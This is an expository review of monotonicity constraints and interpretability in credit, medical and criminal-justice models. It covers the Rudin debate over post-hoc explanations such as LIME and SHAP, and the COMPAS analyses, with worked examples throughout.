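All of these methods take a fixed list of features, but a lender often has a history, such as the share of a credit limit that a borrower used in each of the last 24 months. Lenders usually summarise the history in features such as the average, the maximum and the number of months over the limit. These never fall when the borrower's use in any month rises, so constrained trees that take them as inputs give a score that is monotone in every month. Other popular summaries lack this property. For example, if a feature measures how fast borrowing is growing, higher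 borrowing in the first month makes the growth look slower and can lower the estimated risk.

Tan built a recurrent network, which reads the history one month at a time, that learns its own summaries. It keeps two numbers:

e_t = α·e_{t−1} + g₁(x_t) and m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t)).

Here x_t is the borrower's exposure in month t. The first number is a running total in which older months count for less, at a rate set by α, between 0 and 1. The second is the value for the worst month so far. The functions g₁ and g₂, and the function that turns the final values of the two numbers into a score, are learned but can only rise.

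If α = 0.5, g₁ and g₂ leave the exposures unchanged, and a borrower's monthly exposures are 2, 6 and 4, then the running total goes from 2 to 7 to 7.5, and the worst month is 6. If the middle month had been 8, the total would have ended at 8.5 and the worst month would have been 8. For any history, a higher exposure never lowers either number in its own month, and no later step turns an increase into a decrease.

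The guarantee of monotonicity holds under dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running the network many times with random parts switched off. Each run multiplies some of the non-negative weights by zero and the rest by a positive number, so the network is monotone in every run.

In tests on artificial data, Tan's network reproduced weighted averages of past exposure almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.996). It did worse on the longest unbroken run of months above a limit (0.924) and much worse on a summary of only the early months (0.628). Both of these measures are monotone, so a developer can add them as extra features.

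*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) then tested the method on five real credit data sets. The learned features added nothing when the final model could use a large set of hand-made features without constraints. They helped most when the final model was limited to summaries that an auditor could check.

Tan also let two public economic series influence the network's memory, for example by changing how quickly past exposure fades. The score remains monotone in exposure for any given state of the economy. Tan trained the model on data from a boom and tested it on data from the mortgage crisis. The two series made predictions worse as ordinary features but improved them when used to adjust the memory. On mortgages held by Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, the gain was 0.006 to 0.013 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter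 as riskier than a random borrower who repays.

### Guarantees, proofs and samples

Nobody can check a large model by trying every pair of inputs. A model with 20 features, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a computer evaluating a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to evaluate them all. Evidence of monotonicity therefore comes in three forms.

A model's form, such as non-negative weights or bounded leaves, can guarantee monotonicity by construction. The guarantee covers every input and every future version, since retraining cannot produce a model outside the permitted form. Tan considers this essential for regulated lending. But the guarantee applies only to the model, not to the code that prepares its data. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) therefore distinguishes violations in the model's score from violations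 in the whole system, which can occur even when the model has none. This could happen to a lender whose software calculates savings as a share of income before running the model.

A formal proof of monotonicity covers one trained model, so the developer has to repeat it whenever the model changes. For a smooth model, Chen and Ye state that the proof must show that the lowest slope in any constrained feature, over all possible inputs, is at least zero. Finding that slope is hard. In a ReLU network each unit is either on or off, and the network is a linear function for any fixed pattern of on and off units, but forty units have about a trillion patterns. Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks without restricting their weights, then looked for a negative slope using mixed-integer programming, a method for optimisation problems that include yes/no choices. Solvers of this kind can rule out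 many patterns at once. Sivaraman and colleagues (2020) used a logic solver to find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, and alternated between this search and further training. Both methods allow more flexible networks than restricting the weights does.

A sampled violation rate is only an estimate, but it works on any model that the tester can run. Kriuk moves one feature slightly down and slightly up from a sampled input and compares the two scores:

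D(x) = f(x + h) − f(x − h),

where h changes only the chosen feature and equals 5% of the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The violation rate is the share of inputs for which D has the wrong sign, leaving out inputs where the score changes by no more than a thousandth of its full range. In Kriuk's main test, which predicts the severity of wildfires from weather and location, a model without constraints moved in the wrong direction almost half the time, at a rate of 0.48 to 0.49.

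Because the violation rate leaves out small changes, it can be 100% for a model that ignores a feature for 99% of inputs and whose predictions move the wrong way for the other 1%. A tester should therefore also report how many inputs were counted. The rate also does not indicate how much accuracy a model would lose under a constraint, since Kriuk proves that the two are independent.

Finding no violations in random tests does not prove that a model is monotone. If 3,000 random tests find none, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate for inputs of that kind is below 0.1%. With 10²⁰ possible inputs, there could still be an enormous number of violations.

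### The counterfactual direction test

Abbas and colleagues designed a test based on sampling for their bladder-cancer model. A hospital or lender could apply the same test to other models. It requires the ability to run a model but no access to its internals.

1. Choose the features to test and the direction of each before examining the model. Abbas and colleagues took seven features and their directions from published clinical risk systems.
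2. Take one patient and one feature, and find the next-worse value that occurs among the patients. For tumour stage, this might mean moving from Ta to the more advanced T1.
3. Change the feature to that value, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.
4. Count a violation if the predicted risk falls, and record by how much.
5. Repeat this for every patient and every chosen feature, and report the share of violations and the largest fall for each feature.
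6. Retrain the model on different portions of the data and run the test again, to separate accidental violations from those that keep coming back. Abbas and colleagues did this 50 times.

The same test was run on a constrained version, which had no violations by construction, and on a logistic regression. The unconstrained model often failed the test, especially on features where the constraint conflicted with the data.

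For example, suppose the lender's rule has the extra clause "refuse if income is above 100", and three applicants each have savings of 12, with incomes of 40, 90 and 110. Raising the first applicant's income to 90 does not change the approval. Raising the second's to 110 turns an approval into a refusal, which is a violation. The third applicant already has the highest income, so only two changes are counted and the violation rate is one in two.

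Steps between observed values keep the test realistic because every new value belongs to an actual person, although that person may not share the other features. However, a step can jump over a problem. For example, if a model refuses only incomes between 70 and 80, and the applicants have incomes of 60 and 90, the test finds nothing. Kriuk's small steps would be more likely to find the edge of the refused range, but only if the sample included incomes near 70 or 80. Small steps also suit continuous features better than counts, for which they might produce an impossible value such as 2.1 tumours.

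### What learning a monotone classifier costs in labels

Training a monotone model requires examples with known answers, which can take a lot of work to produce. In Tao's entity-matching example, people label each pair by hand. Tao asks how many labels an algorithm needs if it has the similarity scores for n pairs and can choose which pairs a person labels.

An algorithm that finds the monotone classifier with the fewest errors on n points, with probability above two thirds, must look at a number of labels proportional to n. This holds even if there is only one feature and the algorithm knows in advance how many errors the best classifier makes. Roughly speaking, one unusual label can decide which of two classifiers is better, and finding it may mean checking most of the points.

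The cost can be far lower if a few extra errors are acceptable. Tao allows at most (1 + ε)k* errors, so ε = 0.1 means 10% more than the best classifier makes. The number of labels then depends on the width w of the data. One point dominates another if it is at least as high on every feature, and w is the size of the largest set of points in which none dominates another. Take five pairs of advertisements:

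| Pair | Name similarity | Description similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.8 |

D dominates all the others, and all the others dominate A. In any pair from B, C and E, each is ahead on one feature and behind on the other. These three form the largest set in which none dominates another, so w = 3.

Width matters because one point's label constrains another's only if one of the points dominates the other. If B is a match, a monotone classifier that accepts it must also accept D, but may accept or reject C and E. With a single feature, any two points are comparable, so w = 1. If a monotone classifier can fit all the labels in that case, about ten labels are enough to find the cutoff among 1,000 points, because checking the middle remaining point each time rules out half of them. Any data set of width w can be divided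 into w chains in which each point dominates the one before. In the example, the chains are A–B–D, C and E, and each resembles a problem with one feature.

Tao's first algorithm doesn't need the chains or the width as input. It picks a random point and gets its label. If the label is "match", it accepts every point that dominates this one, and if the label is "no match", it rejects every point that this one dominates. It then removes those points and repeats with the rest. On average it uses on the order of w·log(n/w) labels and makes at most 2k* errors.

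The factor of 2 comes from the risk of starting with a misleading point. Suppose 99 points are non-matches and all dominate a single point that is a match. Rejecting everything makes one error. If the algorithm picks the lone match first, which has a 1 in 100 chance, it accepts all 100 points and makes 99 errors. Otherwise it makes one error, so the average is 1.98 errors.

To get within a factor of 1 + ε, Tao's second algorithm uses a weighted sample of labelled points. It estimates each classifier's number of errors plus an unknown amount that is the same for every classifier, which is enough to see which classifier makes fewer. Estimating the number of errors alone would require looking at nearly all the labels. The algorithm needs on the order of w/ε² labels, times logarithmic factors, and Tao proves that no algorithm can do better, apart from such factors. With w = 50 and ε = 0.1, w/ε²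 is 5,000, and halving ε raises it to 20,000.

These savings shrink as developers add features, because fewer points are comparable. If the features are independent, the chance that one of two random points dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two features and 1 in 512 with ten. When w is close to n, each label determines few others, so a person has to label most of the data.

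## The case for inherently interpretable models

A monotone model can still be too complex to follow. Rudin thinks that for decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, developers should build a model people can read, instead of a black box and then a second model to explain it.

### What she counts as interpretable

Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the subject, such as monotonicity, additivity, causality or physical laws. For tables of data, she often recommends sparse models, which use few features or rules, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

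The definition is broad enough to include a model made of a thousand monotone trees, so her spectrum matters more than the definition. Models that only have to be monotone, or to rely more on the features experts consider important, are at the lightly constrained end. Fully transparent models, in which a reader understands how all the features work together, are at the other end.

The loan rule (income of at least 30 with savings of at least 10, or income of at least 60) is one of the more transparent models. Anyone who reads it can see that an applicant with savings of 5 would still be refused if their income rose from 40 to 50, but would get the loan if it rose to 60.

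### The supposed price in accuracy

Many researchers believe that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated this in 2016 with a graph in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin objects that the graph is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She says that on tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

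Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, though Rudin gives no figure. The project shows one way readability can raise accuracy that a comparison on a fixed data set would miss, but it cannot show how often this happens.

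Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when outcomes are noisy, as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently. She argues that small models usually match the accuracy of large ones on these problems, partly because many different models tend to fit noisy data about equally well. Neural networks dominate vision, language and other problems where the features determine the answer, as when a photograph shows a chair.

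She also defines "small" broadly, to cover anything that fits on a sheet of paper, including additive models and decision trees that a computer has optimised as a whole. She considers linear models too simple for many purposes. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent. An additive model can, but Chen and Ye's credit example showed that such a model can be easy to read and still treat late payments unfairly.

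### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin's best-known argument against explaining black boxes concerns the simple second models built to explain them. If such a model gave the same output as the black box for every possible input, a lender could use it and discard the black box. So if the black box is needed, the simple model must differ from it somewhere. Rudin concludes that "explanations must be wrong", and that if one explanation in ten is wrong, nobody can trust the explanations or the black box.

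The argument works against a surrogate, a simple model offered as a stand-in for the whole black box. Suppose the lender keeps its rule secret and explains it as "we approve people with an income of at least 30 and savings of at least 10." This surrogate would refuse an applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 5, whom the actual rule approves.

Many explanations describe only part of a model's behavior. "An income of 60 is enough, whatever your savings" is true for every applicant, but it doesn't describe how the model treats people who earn less. It couldn't replace the lender's model, so the argument gives no reason to think it false. Rudin's own appendix describes such explanations. A model might refuse a loan if any of several hundred combinations of conditions holds, such as a short credit history together with a bad past debt. The lender needs to show a refused applicant only one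 combination that applies to them, and that is a complete reason for the refusal.

In Rudin's example, the lender can read the rules and so knows that the stated reason is true. With a black box, someone has to verify the reason another way, which monotonicity sometimes makes easy. If a monotone black box refuses an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 5, we know without looking inside the model that it must also refuse everyone whose income and savings are no higher.

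The 10% of cases a surrogate gets wrong are less hidden than Rudin suggests, because the lender can run both models on the applicant's case and see whether they agree. But even if the outputs match, the surrogate may have reached its output in a different way.

In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the black box, but argue that they are still useful to doctors. Rudin's argument doesn't refute this defence, because an approximation can be wrong in places and still help.

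### The right output from the wrong features

Two models can agree on nearly every case while using different features. Rudin's example is a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in her data, so a surrogate could mimic the predictions well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black." That rule would misdescribe what the black box computes and mislead a judge.

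The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, produced by COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use. It reported from a regression that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score, after allowing for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. Rudin reads this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS, and says ProPublica was wrong to infer that COMPAS itself depends on race.

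Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this by reconstructing part of the formula. They assumed that a clean record adds nothing to the score, so the lowest score at each age should show the effect of age alone. If COMPAS used age linearly, as its published guide says, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest general risk scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that.

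ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age groups, which fit such a curve badly, especially among the young. Because race and age are correlated in the data, a regression that models age incorrectly can attribute part of age's effect to race. When Rudin and her co-authors subtracted their age curve and predicted the remainder from criminal history, adding race reduced the error of four kinds of model by only 2% to 3%.

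This weakens ProPublica's inference but doesn't prove the opposite. The general score uses 26 questionnaire items, and Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 22 that cover work, education and drug use. They say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. Their point about age looks fairly secure. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), their reply to critics, reports that the owner of COMPAS defended the published formula as an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope.

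The difference in scores between black and white defendants could be real whatever the formula contains. Rudin would call this finding a summary of predictions, and she wants researchers to stop calling such summaries explanations.

### Missing detail, outside facts and typing errors

An accurate explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin's example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a neural network's output. For one photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, concede that this can be enough to catch a mistake, for instance when the network relied on entirely the wrong part of the picture.

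A true explanation may also not help the person who receives it. A refused borrower might qualify by saving more or by finding a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which is easier for that person. Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are sufficient, because the smallest change by the lender's measure may be the hardest for the borrower to make.

Judges know things that are not in the database. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to allow for that separately. A judge who cannot see how much weight the model gives each factor has no basis for deciding how much to adjust the score.

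Rudin reproduces a points system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for people released between 18 and 24, subtracts one for those released at 40 or older, and adds points for earlier arrests. Suppose a judge thinks a drug treatment programme lowers the risk about as much as being 40 or older. The judge can subtract a point, which would reduce a total of 2 to 1 and the estimated risk from 73.1% to 50%. The judge may be wrong about the programme, but other people can see the adjustment and dispute it. If the judge knew only that a model was monotone in earlier arrests, the judge would have to guess the size of the adjustment.

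Rudin's last objection is that data-entry errors are likely in COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 items. She calculates that if clerks get 1% of the items wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. The exact figure for 130 items is 73%. But the company behind COMPAS, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items assess a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violence score uses at most 26 items. The two counts probably differ because the published formula combines a few subscales, each made from several answers. With 26 items, the chance of at least one error is 23%, which is still high for a score that can influence whether someone stays in jail.

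Secrecy makes errors hard to find. Rudin and her co-authors list a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who got the lowest possible violence score, and they cannot tell whether somebody made a mistake or the formula works that way. Errors also happen with short public formulas, but anyone who has the formula and the record can redo the sum. In California, someone typed too low a figure for criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the defendant was released and killed a bystander before his trial.

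### Three rules against COMPAS

To show what could replace COMPAS, Rudin presents a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

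It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without evaluating them, and it found the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

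On those data the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. In a separate study, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), a simple linear predictor also matched COMPAS's accuracy. equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested their predictor on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. It also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. COMPAS may work, but that doesn't explain why a court should pay for a secret score if a free public one predicts equally well.

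The rule list is monotone in prior offences, because having more of them never changes a prediction from arrest to no arrest. It is not monotone in age. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts no arrest at 19, arrest at 22 and no arrest at 30. If risk should fall with age, the change between 19 and 22 is a violation, even though the model is very transparent. But anyone can find the violation by reading the list's four lines, and extending the second rule down to age 18 would remove it. The effect of that change on accuracy would then need to be checked.

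Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend using the list or basing decisions on age and criminal history alone. They value it because people can see what it computes and criticise it.

### Two proposals for policy

Rudin doubts that companies will change on their own, because a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits to a free model made of three rules. She makes two proposals for high-stakes decisions.

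Rudin's stronger proposal is that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. Governments or charities might pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then publish it. Rudin admits that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

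The weaker proposal lets organisations introduce black boxes but requires them to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. Organisations would at least have to try interpretable methods, and customers and critics could judge whether any gain in accuracy from the black box is worth the loss of transparency.

Both proposals depend on someone seriously trying to build an interpretable model. A company with a black box to sell has little reason to do so, and Rudin herself complains that researchers tune competing methods poorly. Regulators would also have to decide where on her spectrum "interpretable" begins. If a model made of a thousand monotone trees qualifies, a lender could satisfy the stronger proposal with a model that nobody can understand.

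### Interpretable but not transparent

In 2019 Rudin treated secrecy as part of the problem, but more recently she has worked on models that a company can keep secret while still giving true reasons for its decisions. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, observe that a lender with a readable model has a good deal to lose, because a competitor could submit many invented applications, collect the decisions and reasons, and use them to train a copy. Lenders who fear this may prefer a black box with unreliable explanations.

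Their method applies to models that consist of a set of rules, where an applicant who meets any one rule is refused. They define an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant meets. It may add other conditions that are true of the applicant, and it doesn't have to mention other rules. Suppose one rule is to refuse everybody with an income below 5,000. The lender may tell a 19-year-old, "we refused you because your income is below 5,000 and you are 20 or younger." Everyone who fits that description would be refused, but a competitor cannot tell from it that older people with incomes below 5,000 would be refused too. The method picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few of the known refusals as possible.

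Zhong and her co-authors tested this on three credit data sets against an attacker who could send 2,000 applications. On two, the attacker's copy was usually worse than when the lender revealed the full rule, and sometimes hardly better than when it gave no reasons. The advantage was less clear on the third. They also measured how often an explanation for a refusal fitted people whom the model would approve. By construction, this never happened with their method. With LIME, the feature-attribution method, the rates were 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%.

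Zhong and colleagues say explicitly that an explanation need not be complete to be true. Their approach gives up something Rudin asked for earlier, because the lender's staff can see how all the features work together but the applicant cannot. The extra conditions in an explanation may also mislead the applicant. A 19-year-old who learns that the lender refused them for having a low income and being 20 or younger could reasonably wait until 21 and apply again with the same income. The lender would refuse again, because age was never part of the rule.

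## The case for explaining a black box after the fact

Rudin wants organisations to stop using black boxes wherever a readable model performs equally well. The researchers who developed post-hoc explanations do not object to readable models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that a simple model is its own best explanation. But they think the most accurate models for large data sets are often too complex for even experts to follow, so people need a simpler model to explain them.

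### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a single prediction by any classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case in units that people recognise. A text becomes a list of the words in it, and a picture becomes a set of patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of variations, for example by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and run the black box on each.
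3. Give more weight to the variations that are most like the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, using no more than a chosen number of words or patches. The weights in this model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box and x is the case. L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, counting each variation according to its closeness to x, which is π_x. Ω is a penalty for complexity.

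Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 30 and savings of at least 10, or an income of at least 60. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5. If the variations combine incomes of 40 and 45 with savings of 5 and 15, all weighted equally, the lender approves exactly those with savings of 15, so the linear model gives savings a weight of 1 and income a weight of 0. If the incomes are 40 and 65 instead, the lender refuses only the original applicant, and the best linear model gives income and savings a weight of 0.5 each. This second model is off by 0.25 on all four variations, while the first fits perfectly.

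LIME aims to match the black box only near the case being explained, a goal Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. It can also report how well its linear model fits there, so users can discard a poor explanation. In 2016, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of a thousand trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network.

### SHAP

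SHAP measures the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Lundberg and Lee took the rule for dividing it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose we expect an applicant's credit score to be average if we know nothing about them, 10 points above average if we know only their income, 20 if we know only their savings, and 50 if we know both. How much each feature adds depends on which one we learn first.

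| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 10 | 40 |
| Savings, then income | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Income therefore gets 20 points and savings get 30, for a total of 50. Together the two features are worth 20 points more than the sum of what each is worth alone, and averaging over the orders splits the extra 20 equally between them.

With d features, the share of feature i is

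φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other features and v(S) is the worth of knowing S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. To find v(S), SHAP fixes the features in S at the applicant's values and averages the model's output over possible values of the rest.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing up a prediction that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no share, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its share does not fall. But this holds only for a given definition of v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known, and there are several ways to average over the unknown features.

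*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Even twenty features have more than a million subsets, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values. Tree SHAP is a faster version for models made of decision trees.

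### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered a loan if that income had been £45,000. Ideally a counterfactual explanation changes the input as little as possible, so the software searches for the nearest input that leads to a different decision.

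Finding the nearest change requires a common scale for income and savings. A usual choice is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median. The refused applicant above could qualify with 5 more in savings or 20 more in income. If the deviations are 4 for savings and 10 for income, the distances are 1.25 and 2, and the applicant is told to save more. If another lender's customers differ less in their savings, with a deviation of 2, the distances are 2.5 and 2, and the same applicant is told to raise their income instead.

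Barocas and colleagues object that such a scale depends on the lender's data and not on how hard each change is for the applicant. Wachter and colleagues partly avoid the problem by suggesting that lenders offer several different counterfactuals.

SHAP explains the same refusal by comparing the applicant with other people. Suppose the comparison group is four people, one for each combination of an income of 20 or 70 with savings of 5 or 15. The lender approves two of them, so the average is 0.5. SHAP gives the applicant's income and savings a share of −0.25 each, although the applicant is 20 short on income and 5 short on savings. The shares describe how each feature counted against the applicant, so an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs the counterfactual.

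### Why not just build a readable model?

An organisation may depend on a model that it bought, or that it could not afford to rebuild. It can still use LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual explanations, because they only require the ability to run the model. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a method designed for any classifier will also work on future ones, and lets a team compare very different models in the same way.

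Pictures, text and speech are the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal, and she accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language. A short rule about individual pixels would be useless because a pixel means nothing by itself, and the same is true of the individual air-pressure measurements in a speech recording. LIME avoids this problem by describing the model's behaviour in terms of words or image patches, even when the model uses neither. When Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which suggests the mistake was understandable.

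A person affected by a decision may also not need to know how the whole model works. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that somebody who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a serious problem for an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal. It matters less for counterfactual explanations, since anyone who can run the model can check whether it approves the altered application.

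Companies have their own reasons to like these explanations. Barocas and colleagues point out that the explanations put no limit on a model's complexity, protect trade secrets and seem to make legal compliance automatic. They also let the company decide which features the applicant hears about.

### Finding faults

Developers can use explanations to find mistakes that accuracy scores don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages in old internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

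The team then trained a second classifier without many of these accidental clues. It scored only 88.6% on the test messages, but it got 69.0% right on web pages about the two subjects, compared with 57.3% for the original. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations for removal, in three rounds of less than four minutes each.

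The best-known example is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained on pictures in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, but the change is large. Still, snow is an easy fault to recognise once LIME has highlighted it. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that highlighting patches of an image cannot explain a model that calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", because the colour is everywhere.

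### Useful falsehoods

Rudin says that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. Some philosophers reply that science is full of useful, deliberate falsehoods, which they call idealisations. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The false assumption makes this clear, whereas a more accurate equation would hide it.

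Will Fleisher defended methods like LIME on these grounds in 2022, as Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs*. A LIME explanation is simpler than the black box, picks out the features that made a difference and focuses on one pattern in the model's behaviour. On this view, a weight of zero is like the assumption about the particles, because it is false of the model as a whole but shows that the feature makes no difference near this case.

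In the loan example, LIME gave income a weight of zero when the variations stayed close to the applicant. This simplification helps an applicant who wonders whether an income of 45 would have been enough, but harms one who could find a job that pays 60.

Sullivan agrees that falsehood by itself is not the problem, and asks whether each distortion suits its purpose. Her example of a bad distortion comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This simplified the calculation but put too much of the blame on farms.

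Sullivan suggests two tests for explanations meant to show what made the difference. The first is whether the simple model matches the black box's output in every case. In one study, the best feature-attribution method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The second is whether the black box's decision stays the same if we remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant. She knew of no experiment that tested this directly, though other researchers had built models that hid their most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

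She concludes that these methods often fail as idealisations, and that counterfactual explanations can fail too. If a lender's model relied mainly on race, an explanation limited to what the applicant can change would leave out the main reason for the refusal. Lenders could honestly present such an explanation as advice, but not as an account of the decision.

One of Sullivan's remedies is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. Someone would then have to decide what to do when the methods conflict, and several explanations may confuse an applicant, so she thinks this remedy may only suit engineers who audit models. Fleisher therefore answers the claim that post-hoc explanations cannot work in principle, but a lender who relies on his defence still has to show that a particular explanation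 is good enough.

### Constraints and attributions together

Many people who explain black boxes also want them to be monotone. Credit scoring is the clearest example, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* describes monotonicity constraints as a step from unconstrained black boxes towards interpretable models. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) trains boosted trees with these constraints on credit card data and explains each prediction with Shapley values. It then checks the constraints by plotting how the prediction changes as one feature varies, both for a single customer and on average.

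That example sets the direction of each constraint by the sign of the feature's correlation with default. This is convenient but adds no knowledge from outside the data. A feature's correlation with the outcome can also have the opposite sign from its effect with all else fixed, as in the horse-racing model.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) relies instead on expert knowledge, using a neural network that is monotone in six of its ten features. Training penalises violations of monotonicity and increases the penalty until none are found. The paper argues that all models for credit decisions should satisfy such constraints, because a model that breaks them cannot give refused applicants reasonable explanations. Researchers are still developing attribution methods, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026)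 connects another attribution measure to the reasons that lenders give.

Combining attributions with monotonicity constraints makes sense because an attribution gives the size of a feature's effect while the constraint fixes its direction. In the widely used version of SHAP that averages over the unknown features without regard to the known ones, an applicant's savings, feature i, affect only the first term of each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If the model's output never falls as savings rise, then raising savings while the other features stay the same cannot lower that term or the SHAP value for savings. An applicant with the lowest savings in the comparison group can therefore never get a positive SHAP value for savings.

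A constraint also affects how much we can learn from a single explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that for arbitrarily complex models, common types of explanation for one prediction support no conclusions about others, though they think this may matter little for debugging. The explanations become informative for restricted classes of models, such as shallow decision trees. They do not study monotone models, but the same reasoning applies, since a monotone model's decision on one applicant determines its decisions on many others.

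Some researchers want monotonicity but don't accept a black box. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) treats monotonicity as a practical requirement for insurance prices and builds it into an additive neural network with extra terms for pairs of features that interact. Insurers can see exactly what the network does without a second model to explain it.

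### Opaque models in science

Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about the world. If a neural network predicts a disease well, they may hope that its most important features reveal what causes the disease. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the usual doubt that a model can give us this understanding, since it seems we must first understand the model itself. Sullivan challenged that doubt in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She thinks an opaque model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided scientists have enough evidence linking the model to the phenomenon.

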